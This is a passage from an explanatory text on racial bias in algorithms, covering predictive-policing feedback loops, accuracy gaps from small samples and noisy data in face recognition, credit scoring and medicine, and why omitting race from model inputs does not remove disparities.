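Here μₙ is the square's usual rate, and the sum runs over its earlier recorded crimes, each at a time tᵢ. Each new record raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The formula does not include race.

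For every day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the squares with the highest forecasts to receive extra patrols. Black residents lived in flagged squares at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. In this first result, the algorithm carried forward the pattern in the old records, with no feedback involved.

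To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime in the flagged squares, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for flagged squares and those for other squares then kept growing. The simulation shows what would follow if patrols found more crime, but it doesn't measure how much more they find.

Critics of the Oakland study objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used reports of crime instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that reports are also skewed because some communities call the police more readily than others. The objection about drugs still matters, since officers find drug offences largely by looking for them, whereas people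 usually report burglaries themselves. But the use of PredPol to forecast drug crime was not purely hypothetical. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) mentions emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company's forecasts covered drug crime.

Some people also questioned whether drug users' homes are a good guide to where drug crime happens. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. Sales could easily happen in different places, so the estimated map is rough, but the feedback result does not depend on it.

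### An urn that fills with its own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a model simple enough to solve. A city has one officer and two districts, north and south. An urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in the north and one black ball for every recorded crime in the south. Each day:

1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. With r red and b black balls, the officer goes north with probability r/(r + b).
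2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_N in the north, or λ_S in the south.
3. If the officer finds one, the department returns the ball with another of the same colour. Otherwise it just returns the ball.

Suppose two districts have equal crime rates, but the old records contain 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south. An officer sent out in proportion to these records will go north 60 per cent of the time and find 60 per cent of new crimes there, which seems to confirm the records. As new crimes are added, the north's expected share stays at 60 per cent, so more patrols will not reveal that the rates are equal. In the long run, its actual share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40. If the records start with just one crime in each district, every final split between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

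Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the district with more crime tends to 100 per cent. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent in the north and 11 per cent in the south, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each. A fair split of patrols would send the officer south 11/21 of the time, or 52.4 per cent, which is also the south's share of the first new records. But once the urn is 52.4 per cent black, the officer goes south more often, and the south's share of new records rises to 54.8 per cent. This happens because the department counts the higher crime rate twice, once when it decides where to patrol and again when it records what the patrol found.

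The proof covers only the limit and does not show how long a city would take to approach it. A rough calculation from the update rule suggests that this urn, starting with 50 balls of each colour, would need more than a trillion records before the south's share reached 90 per cent. When districts are this similar, the lasting effect of the old records is a more realistic worry than runaway growth in the south's share.

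The drift can be much faster when rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated Oakland's two busiest districts for drug crime, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave every ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share moved towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

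Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how closely police were watching. After the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If patrols go north 90 per cent of the time, the department keeps one in ten of the crimes found there and nine in ten of those found in the south. The expected additions are then

- north: 0.9 × λ_N × 0.1 = 0.09 λ_N
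- south: 0.1 × λ_S × 0.9 = 0.09 λ_S

so new balls arrive in the same ratio as the true rates, whatever the urn contained before. A department could get the same effect by keeping every record and weighting it by one over the chance that police were there, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the corrected urn settles at 52.4 per cent for the south.

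The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could use it without access to a vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm in year-long simulations, the forecasts remained noisy but stayed around the right ratio instead of drifting away from it.

The method corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers stop more people in the north than in the south on patrols of the same length, they will find a larger share of the north's crime than of the south's, and the corrected urn will settle on that skewed ratio. Ensign and colleagues assume this does not happen and acknowledge that the solution might fail if it did.

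Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight and found that their urn model still settled on the wrong split of patrols. But the error may be small. Working through their rule for Oakland's two busiest districts gives the busier one about 60 per cent of patrols, when it should have 57. This estimate assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both districts. A force that forecasts burglary from victims' calls is therefore much less prone to runaway feedback than one that forecasts drug offences from its own arrests.

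### Evidence from real police forces

Police adopted such systems quickly. In a 2014 survey of American police departments, reported in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 per cent said they already used predictive policing and 70 per cent expected to introduce it within two to five years. Oakland decided against it, and nearby Richmond cancelled its contract with PredPol. Los Angeles, an early customer, stopped using the software in 2020. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when the company SoundThinking took over parts of its business.

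Predictive policing has continued since the company closed. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

Independent studies of deployed systems are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. The Markup (2021), working with the news site Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of American agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. This is good evidence that the burden of extra patrols fell unequally, but it does not establish a feedback loop, because the same map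 could result from victims reporting more crime in those neighbourhoods year after year.

The main field experiment found no added disparity. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, drew the map, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

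The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. They roughly doubled inside the boxes, but the algorithm's boxes were also in places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

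Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want a replication. But random assignment makes the comparison strong, and the result is evidence against the fear that officers will arrest more Black and Latino people when they believe they are in a high-crime box. The trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for forecasts based on arrests or on offences that police have more discretion to pursue.

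Comparing the algorithm with analysts limits what the trial can show about feedback. The analysts presumably worked from much the same crime records as the algorithm, so if those records were skewed, both kinds of map would have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods and the trial would have found no difference. Because the two kinds of day alternated within each division, crimes that officers discovered on an algorithm day also entered records that the analysts could use the next morning, so a feedback loop would have affected both sides of the comparison.

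Other research helps to show where a feedback loop is plausible. Isaac describes how New York's police began to pursue people for having marijuana in public, and recorded arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such records clearly depend on police activity, while victims' reports respond to it much less. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which having 10 per cent more officers per resident was associated with a rise of about 1.5 per cent in the rate at which households reported thefts.

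Police records also depend on whether victims report crimes. According to research that Isaac reviews, Americans reported only 32 per cent of property crimes to the police between 1973 and 2005, and victims who were not white were less likely to report. A forecast based on victims' reports could therefore send too few patrols to the neighbourhoods of victims who are not white, the opposite of the error in Oakland.

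No experiment described here followed a deployed system's records long enough to see whether its forecasts drifted away from the crime they were supposed to predict. To test that, a police force would have to assign whole districts, instead of single days, to the algorithm or to the analysts, keep the two sets of records apart for several years, and regularly ask residents in both groups of districts what crimes they had suffered.

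## Small samples and poor measurement for some groups

A model can be less accurate for a racial group that has few records in the training data or whose members the features measure poorly. This can happen even when no outcome is missing or wrong, as would be the case if a hospital tested every patient or a lender learned how every loan turned out.

### Why minimising average error favours the larger group

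With two groups, the average error that training minimises is

(share of A × average error in A) + (share of B × average error in B).

If A supplies 90 per cent of the records, an improvement for A counts nine times as much as an equal improvement for B.

Suppose a model must predict the same number for 100 people. The true value is 0 for the 90 people in group A and 10 for the 10 people in group B. If the model predicts c, the average squared error is 0.9c² + 0.1(10 − c)², which is lowest when c is 1.

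| Prediction | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A developer who wanted equal errors could count each member of B nine times, which would move the best prediction to 5. But the average error would nearly triple, and everyone in A would be worse off. (If the developer minimised the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the best prediction would be 0, and B would have no influence at all.)

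The conflict disappears if a feature separates the groups, because the model can then predict 0 for one and 10 for the other. It also disappears if the same features imply the same outcome in both groups. Being outnumbered harms a group most when a feature means different things in different groups, as missed appointments did in the hospital example, and the model can't tell the groups apart.

### Bias, variance and noise

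In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a gap in accuracy into three parts. They consider training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size.

- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features.
- Bias is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from that best one. The word has nothing to do with prejudice here.
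- Variance is the error that arises because the predictions change from sample to sample.

For squared error, a group's average error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three terms. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result, with some extra weights, for false positive and false negative rates.

Suppose 20 per cent of people in both group A and group B default on their loans, and no feature helps to predict who will. The best prediction is 0.2 for everyone, and its average squared error of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 is all noise. A lender with 1,000 records from A and 25 from B will typically estimate A's default rate to within about 1.3 percentage points but miss B's by about 8. The larger error for B is due to variance, and more records from B would reduce it. The earlier single prediction for 100 people was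 a case of bias, since a larger sample with the same mix of groups would leave the prediction at 1.

Each part has its own remedy. A more flexible model reduces bias, more records reduce variance, and only new or better features reduce noise.

If noise differs between the groups, no model can equalise their errors without adding bias or variance, which usually means making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones. Chen and colleagues think this is hard to justify in medicine when a hospital could measure additional variables. Noise can also differ between groups whose data are equally good, because an event that happens to half of a group is harder to predict than one that happens to a fifth of it. In the loan example, the noise would rise from 0.16 to 0.25 if the default rate rose to 50 per cent.

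To find out whether more records would help, a developer can train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error with n records = α × n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is what would remain with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues estimated δ for men and women in the Adult income dataset. With the full dataset, the false negative rates differed by 6 points and the false positive rates by about 8. They estimated that unlimited data would reduce the first gap to about 4 points and leave the second unchanged.

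They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent of the records, while white patients made up 71 per cent, so a small group does not always get the worst predictions. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups, although some of those groups must have been tiny, so chance may explain part of the range.

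### Face recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to the accuracy of commercial face software in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found that the programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software reports a match if the similarity between the two lists passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

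In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

False negatives and false positives have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that poor photographs produce false negatives, for example when a camera under-exposes dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training images included few faces from some groups. The model then learns little about how to tell members of those groups apart, and can give two different people a high similarity score.

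Recent algorithms can still have large gaps in error rates between groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) gave results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched pairs of men born in Poland in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana in about 1 in 1,550.

Searching a whole database is harder because the software compares one face with everyone in it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of border photographs of about 350,000 people. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and one 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the size of the disparity depends heavily on which algorithm a buyer chooses.

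The make-up of the database affects these ratios. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to produce a false match. If false matches rise in proportion to those numbers, the difference in group size accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a factor of about 60. The database held 10,675 West African women, and the same correction raises their factor from 19 to about 50. These estimates are rough because some false matches are between people from different groups.

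British police run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million photographs of people taken into custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software the police used. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database also contained a picture of the volunteer in some searches but not in others.

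With no threshold, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. Problems arise when the person is not in the database, because the software should then return nobody.

| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Black | White | Wrong person returned: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
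| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so the combined figure of 5.5 per cent describes neither group. For this reason, *Towards better Data Science to address racial bias and health equity* recommends collecting data that researchers can break down by race and sex together. The white rate is so small that its exact ratio to the other rates means little, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

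A false positive may make a suspect of someone in the database, usually a person of the same race and sex as the person in the searched photograph. A threshold of 0.90 removes that risk in the test but misses more people, especially Black people. The Home Office states that at the setting police use, the software finds over 99 per cent of people who are in the database. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap in false positives is large. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

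The government has bought a replacement algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on it reports settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. The laboratory's 2023 test of London's live face recognition had a similar result. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that variation by race was not significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but was significant at 0.58 and 0.56.

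A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software returned a wrong person in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and in none for white people. The laboratory judged this difference too small to assess with its sample. At that rate, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would produce about 12 false leads.

Trained staff check every possible match before British police act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that such checks are not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its mistakes tend to come in hard cases. By March 2026, false matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched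 with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence. Cases like this result from bad photographs and bad police work as well as from the algorithm, so the count does not measure how much of the harm comes from unequal error rates.

### Speech and blood oxygen

Koenecke and colleagues found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) that leading commercial systems made more mistakes transcribing Black Americans than white Americans. The gap remained when speakers used identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble with the sound of Black speakers' voices, regardless of grammar or vocabulary. Human listeners can transcribe these recordings, so the sound contains the necessary information, and training on more recordings of Black speakers should help.

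Collecting more data helps less when the instrument is faulty, because the new readings will have the same fault. A pulse oximeter, for example, is a finger clip that uses light to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared its readings with blood samples and found that it missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients.

If the clip read exactly two points too high for every Black patient, a model with race as an input could learn to correct for it. A model without that input would tend to learn what a reading means for the larger group. But if the error varies among Black patients, for example with skin tone, a single correction will be too large for some and too small for others. The hospital would then need a better device or more blood tests.

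### Thin credit files

Some people's credit files are accurate but nearly empty. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million Americans and a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0. They inferred people's race or ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group.

Because refused applicants have no mortgage to repay, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the two years after they applied. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants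 than for the rest.

To find the cause of the gap, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9 per cent of them from minorities. Neither giving both groups equal weight nor training a separate model for each group meaningfully narrowed the gap, even with machine learning models that used 219 features. Equal weighting should have helped if the models had been fitting the majority at the minority's expense, and separate models should have helped if the same features had meant different things in each group.

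Differences in applicants' credit files accounted for 46 per cent of the accuracy gap between minority applicants and others. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later defaults harder to predict.

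The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some borrowers used payday lenders, whose records rarely reach the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority workers' incomes are less stable, which would make a first default harder to foresee, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

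Thin files can also perpetuate themselves, because each refusal keeps another account off the file.

### How noise turns into unequal decisions

Whether a less accurate score leads to fewer loans depends on how the lender treats an uncertain signal and where it sets the cut-off.

When a signal is weak, the best prediction stays close to the average for the person's group. Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender uses a standard formula for this, which with a single signal is

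x = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀).

Here s is the signal, such as a credit score, and μ is the group's average. The precision h is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. A noisier signal has a smaller h, which brings the prediction x closer to μ.

Suppose true creditworthiness has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the lender accepts anyone with a prediction above 60. For A, h is four times h₀, and for B the two are equal. One applicant from each group has a signal of 68. The prediction is (4 × 68 + 50) / 5 = 64.4 for the applicant from A and (68 + 50) / 2 = 59 for the applicant from B, so the lender accepts only the first. If true creditworthiness and errors both follow a normal curve, the lender accepts about 13 per cent of A and 8 per cent of B, although 16 per cent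 of each group have a true creditworthiness above 60.

With a cut-off of 40, the effect reverses, and the lender accepts 87 per cent of A and 92 per cent of B. Noise hides bad risks as well as good ones, so it hurts a group when the lender is selective and helps it when the lender accepts nearly everybody.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that in the mortgage market, the typical error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In their simulations, making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the rise in minority approvals came from approving people who had been refused even though lending to them would have been efficient. The simulation results rely on simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed errors, so they are less certain than the measured gap in accuracy.

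Weak features have another effect when the groups' averages differ. Suppose the average is 55 in A and 45 in B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the lender's cut-off is 50. The share it accepts depends on how much of the variation within each group the features explain:

| Variation explained | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 69% | 31% |
| Half | 76% | 24% |
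| A tenth | 94% | 6% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, every member of A gets a prediction of 55 and every member of B gets 45. The lender accepts all of A and none of B, even though 31 per cent of B are above the cut-off and 31 per cent of A are below it. The predictions are right on average for both groups in every row, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem.

The table assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, either from a race column or from a proxy for race, such as a medical image. Without that information, the prediction in the last row would be 50 for everyone, and the lender would have no basis for choosing between applicants.

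### When more data closes the gap

Collecting more records of the same kind helps when the error is still falling as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from book reviews less accurately for books by women than for books by men, and estimated that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap. But when they split income data by group and trained a separate model on each part, errors rose for both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

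Balanced training data probably narrows racial gaps in false face matches. In NIST's 2019 tests, algorithms developed in Asia had no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. This suggests that the training images matter, but the developers may have differed in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists expects better-balanced images to reduce the gaps but not end them in the near term. Developers often do not know who appears in the millions of pictures they collect from the internet, and nobody has established whether to balance the pictures by race, skin tone or face shape.

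Balancing the credit data had almost no benefit because the minority files contained little credit history, and weighting them more heavily didn't add any. Adding records can even do harm if their labels are biased, as in the experiments described earlier.

When noise is the problem, Chen and colleagues suggest that developers find where better features are needed by looking for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among managers and executives in the income data, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women but only 16 per cent of the high-earning men, while the gap in other occupations was much smaller. More detailed job categories for managers might help, though a plausible new feature can prove useless, as one did in the payday loan records.

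*Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tool from Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks medical training data for bias. What such a tool can find depends on what the hospital recorded. A count of patients by race will show that a dataset has too few Black patients, but finding that their oxygen readings are too high requires comparing the readings with blood samples.

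## Why removing race from the inputs does not remove the gap

Neither COMPAS nor the hospital's cost model took race as an input, yet both produced racial gaps. Withholding race is the most common safeguard against such gaps. Mayson calls it an almost universal orthodoxy in criminal justice, where lawyers generally think using race would be unconstitutional. The safeguard fails because the other features usually carry much of the same information as race. Leaving race out can also cause the model to give those features the wrong weights.

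### How other features reveal race

In the lender's example, 60 of the 80 applicants with a missed payment came from group B. Someone who knew only that an applicant had missed a payment could guess group B and be right 75 per cent of the time. A feature that carries information about race is called a proxy for race.

A real credit file has dozens of features, and several weak proxies for race can combine into a strong one. Suppose the groups are the same size, and three features are each twice as common in B as in A and unrelated to one another within each group. The odds that an applicant with one of these features belongs to B are 2 to 1. For an applicant with all three, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

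If the lender removed missed payments from the model's inputs, every applicant would get a score of 0.3, the overall default rate, and the racial gap would disappear. But 0.3 is above the lender's threshold of 0.14, so the lender would refuse all 200 applicants, including 108 who had no missed payments and would have repaid.

A less drastic option is to keep only features that help to predict default but are equally common in both groups. A model using these features could still rank applicants, but its average score would be 0.3 for each group, too high for A (where 20 per cent default) and too low for B (where 40 per cent do). Mayson expects this loss of accuracy when developers remove whatever correlates with race from a model that predicts an event that is more common in one group.

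### What three arrests mean in New Orleans

Mayson's New Orleans example, in which three past arrests meant little for a Black man and a lot for a white man, involves a different problem. Suppose that, for the same conduct, police arrest Black men once for every two offences and white men once for every six. In each group, half the men have committed 6 offences and half have committed 18, and each man will commit the same number again.

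| Past offences | Arrests, if white | Arrests, if Black |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 | 3 | 9 |

Three arrests therefore correspond to 6 offences for a Black man and 18 for a white man. A race-blind model trained to predict future offences has to give everyone with three arrests the same score, the average, 12. That is 6 too many for the Black men and 6 too few for the white men. The model correctly predicts 6 for men with one arrest, all of whom are white, and 18 for men with nine, all of whom are Black. The average prediction is 9 for white men and 15 for Black men, although both groups commit 12 offences on average. With race as an input, every prediction would be right and the gap would disappear.

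For a linear model, the size of this error follows from the omitted-variable formula. Suppose the correct rule is

y = a + bx + cg,

where x is a feature and g is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A model that uses only x will give it the weight cov(x, y) / var(x). Substituting the correct rule for y turns this into

b + c × cov(x, g) / var(x).

The second term is the bias. It is zero only if race makes no difference once x is known (c = 0) or if x is unrelated to race.

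To apply this to the table, let x be the number of times a man's arrests have tripled from one, so that one, three and nine arrests become 0, 1 and 2. The correct rule is y = 6 + 12x − 12g, with g = 1 for Black men. The variance of x is 0.5 and its covariance with g is 0.25, so the race-blind weight is 12 − 12 × (0.25 / 0.5) = 6, half the correct weight. The predictions are 6, 12 and 18, as before.

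Leaving out g has the same effect as replacing it with the best linear guess at g from the other features. A man with three arrests is equally likely to be Black or white, so the guess is 0.5 and his prediction is 6 + 12 − 6 = 12. If the other features revealed race perfectly, the guess would always be right, and removing the race column would not change any prediction. The bias can also go the other way if one group faces a higher risk for reasons missing from the data, because the features common in that group will then get too much weight.

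All this assumes that the label records actual offences. Suppose instead that the label is rearrest, and that police go on arresting Black men three times as often per offence. A Black man with three past arrests will commit six more offences and a white man with three will commit 18, but each will be arrested three more times. The race-blind model then predicts rearrest perfectly, and adding race cannot improve it. So adding race as an input corrects the New Orleans problem only where the label records the two groups' offences more evenly than past arrests do.

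Mayson's real-world evidence comes from labels that may meet this condition. Developers working with different datasets found that past misdemeanour convictions predicted a later arrest for serious crime less well for people of colour than for white people. The usual response is to drop the feature. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with past convictions for this reason, even though its model became less accurate. Mayson would prefer a model that weighs each feature differently by race, which machine learning can do but a simple checklist cannot. She also cites an analysis of national college admissions data, in which adding race to an algorithm improved the predicted grades of the students it admitted and could increase the share of them who were Black.

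Sociologists have criticised race-blind rules for longer than computer scientists have. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) applies Bonilla-Silva's work on colour-blind racism, an ideology that justifies racial inequality by appearing neutral. One of its forms is to apply the same policy to everyone while ignoring who was excluded before. A rule that counts three arrests equally for both men fits that description. But the criticism does not supply the correct weights for those arrests, which depend on how unequal the policing was.

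### Race in medical images

A developer can look for proxies for race in a list of columns, but the features in an X-ray are pixels, and radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also performed well on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

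The researchers found no obvious explanation. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density combined with age gave 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. The information was not confined to one part of the image, since models given only a ninth of it usually did almost as well as models given the whole. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but the models still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

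Other researchers suspect that much of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe earlier work showing that technical settings, such as view angle, contribute heavily. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological cues. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions but did much worse on race. The source of the signal matters because hospitals can position patients differently, so a model that relies on positioning may fail at another hospital.

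A model can also learn information about race without being trained to predict it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Gichoya study, describes a network that was trained to detect disease and then frozen, with only its last layer replaced by one that predicted race. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86. Gichoya and colleagues worry that if such a model misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice.

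### Whether diagnostic models use what they encode

A network can contain information about race without using it for diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. They measured how well each model's internal features predicted race, age or sex, and how much more often the model missed disease in one group than in another. The two measures rose together, with a correlation of 0.71 for race and missed fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and wrongly declaring a patient healthy.

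Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation supports that but doesn't prove it, because a setting that makes a network encode more about race could also affect its errors in some other way. Sutariya and Petersen describe two findings by Glocker and colleagues that suggest racial shortcuts are minor. Networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on a general collection of photographs. Racial gaps in missed disease also tended to disappear after the researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

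Some correction methods gave more weight to groups on which the model did badly. Others penalised the network whenever a second model could identify a patient's group from the network's internal features. At the original hospital, several of these methods nearly closed the gaps between groups in missed disease with little loss of overall accuracy, although models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

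The improvement often did not carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the models on such images for 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new images, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. For example, a model trained on Stanford's X-rays wrongly classified men and women as healthy at the same rate at Stanford, but in Boston that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

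The models that stayed fairest on average were those whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics, even if other models had smaller gaps in Boston. This finding can help a hospital choose between models, but most of the evidence for it concerns age and sex. Only one of the five outside datasets recorded race, so at most eight of the 42 comparisons could have involved race.

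In 2026, Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the racial information directly by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs before training. At the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping did not change how well the network's features predicted race. At a new hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely moved, from 0.742 to 0.738. The average racial difference in diagnostic AUC there also narrowed slightly, from 0.078 to 0.068. Blacking out everything except the lungs removed more of the racial information but made diagnosis clearly worse.

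Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a mathematical method to erase the information about race, sex and age that a linear model could recover. They then compared how often models classified sick patients as healthy. In one network, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but given the uncertainty, the true change could have been zero. In another, it fell from 10.6 to 9.6. The method worked better for age, where the gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points in the first network. More flexible models could still recover some racial information afterwards, so the results do not rule out a racial shortcut, but they suggest that removing the linearly recoverable information about race is not enough to eliminate the racial gap.

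### The case against race in clinical formulas

Some medical formulas use race explicitly. According to Durham (2025), 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

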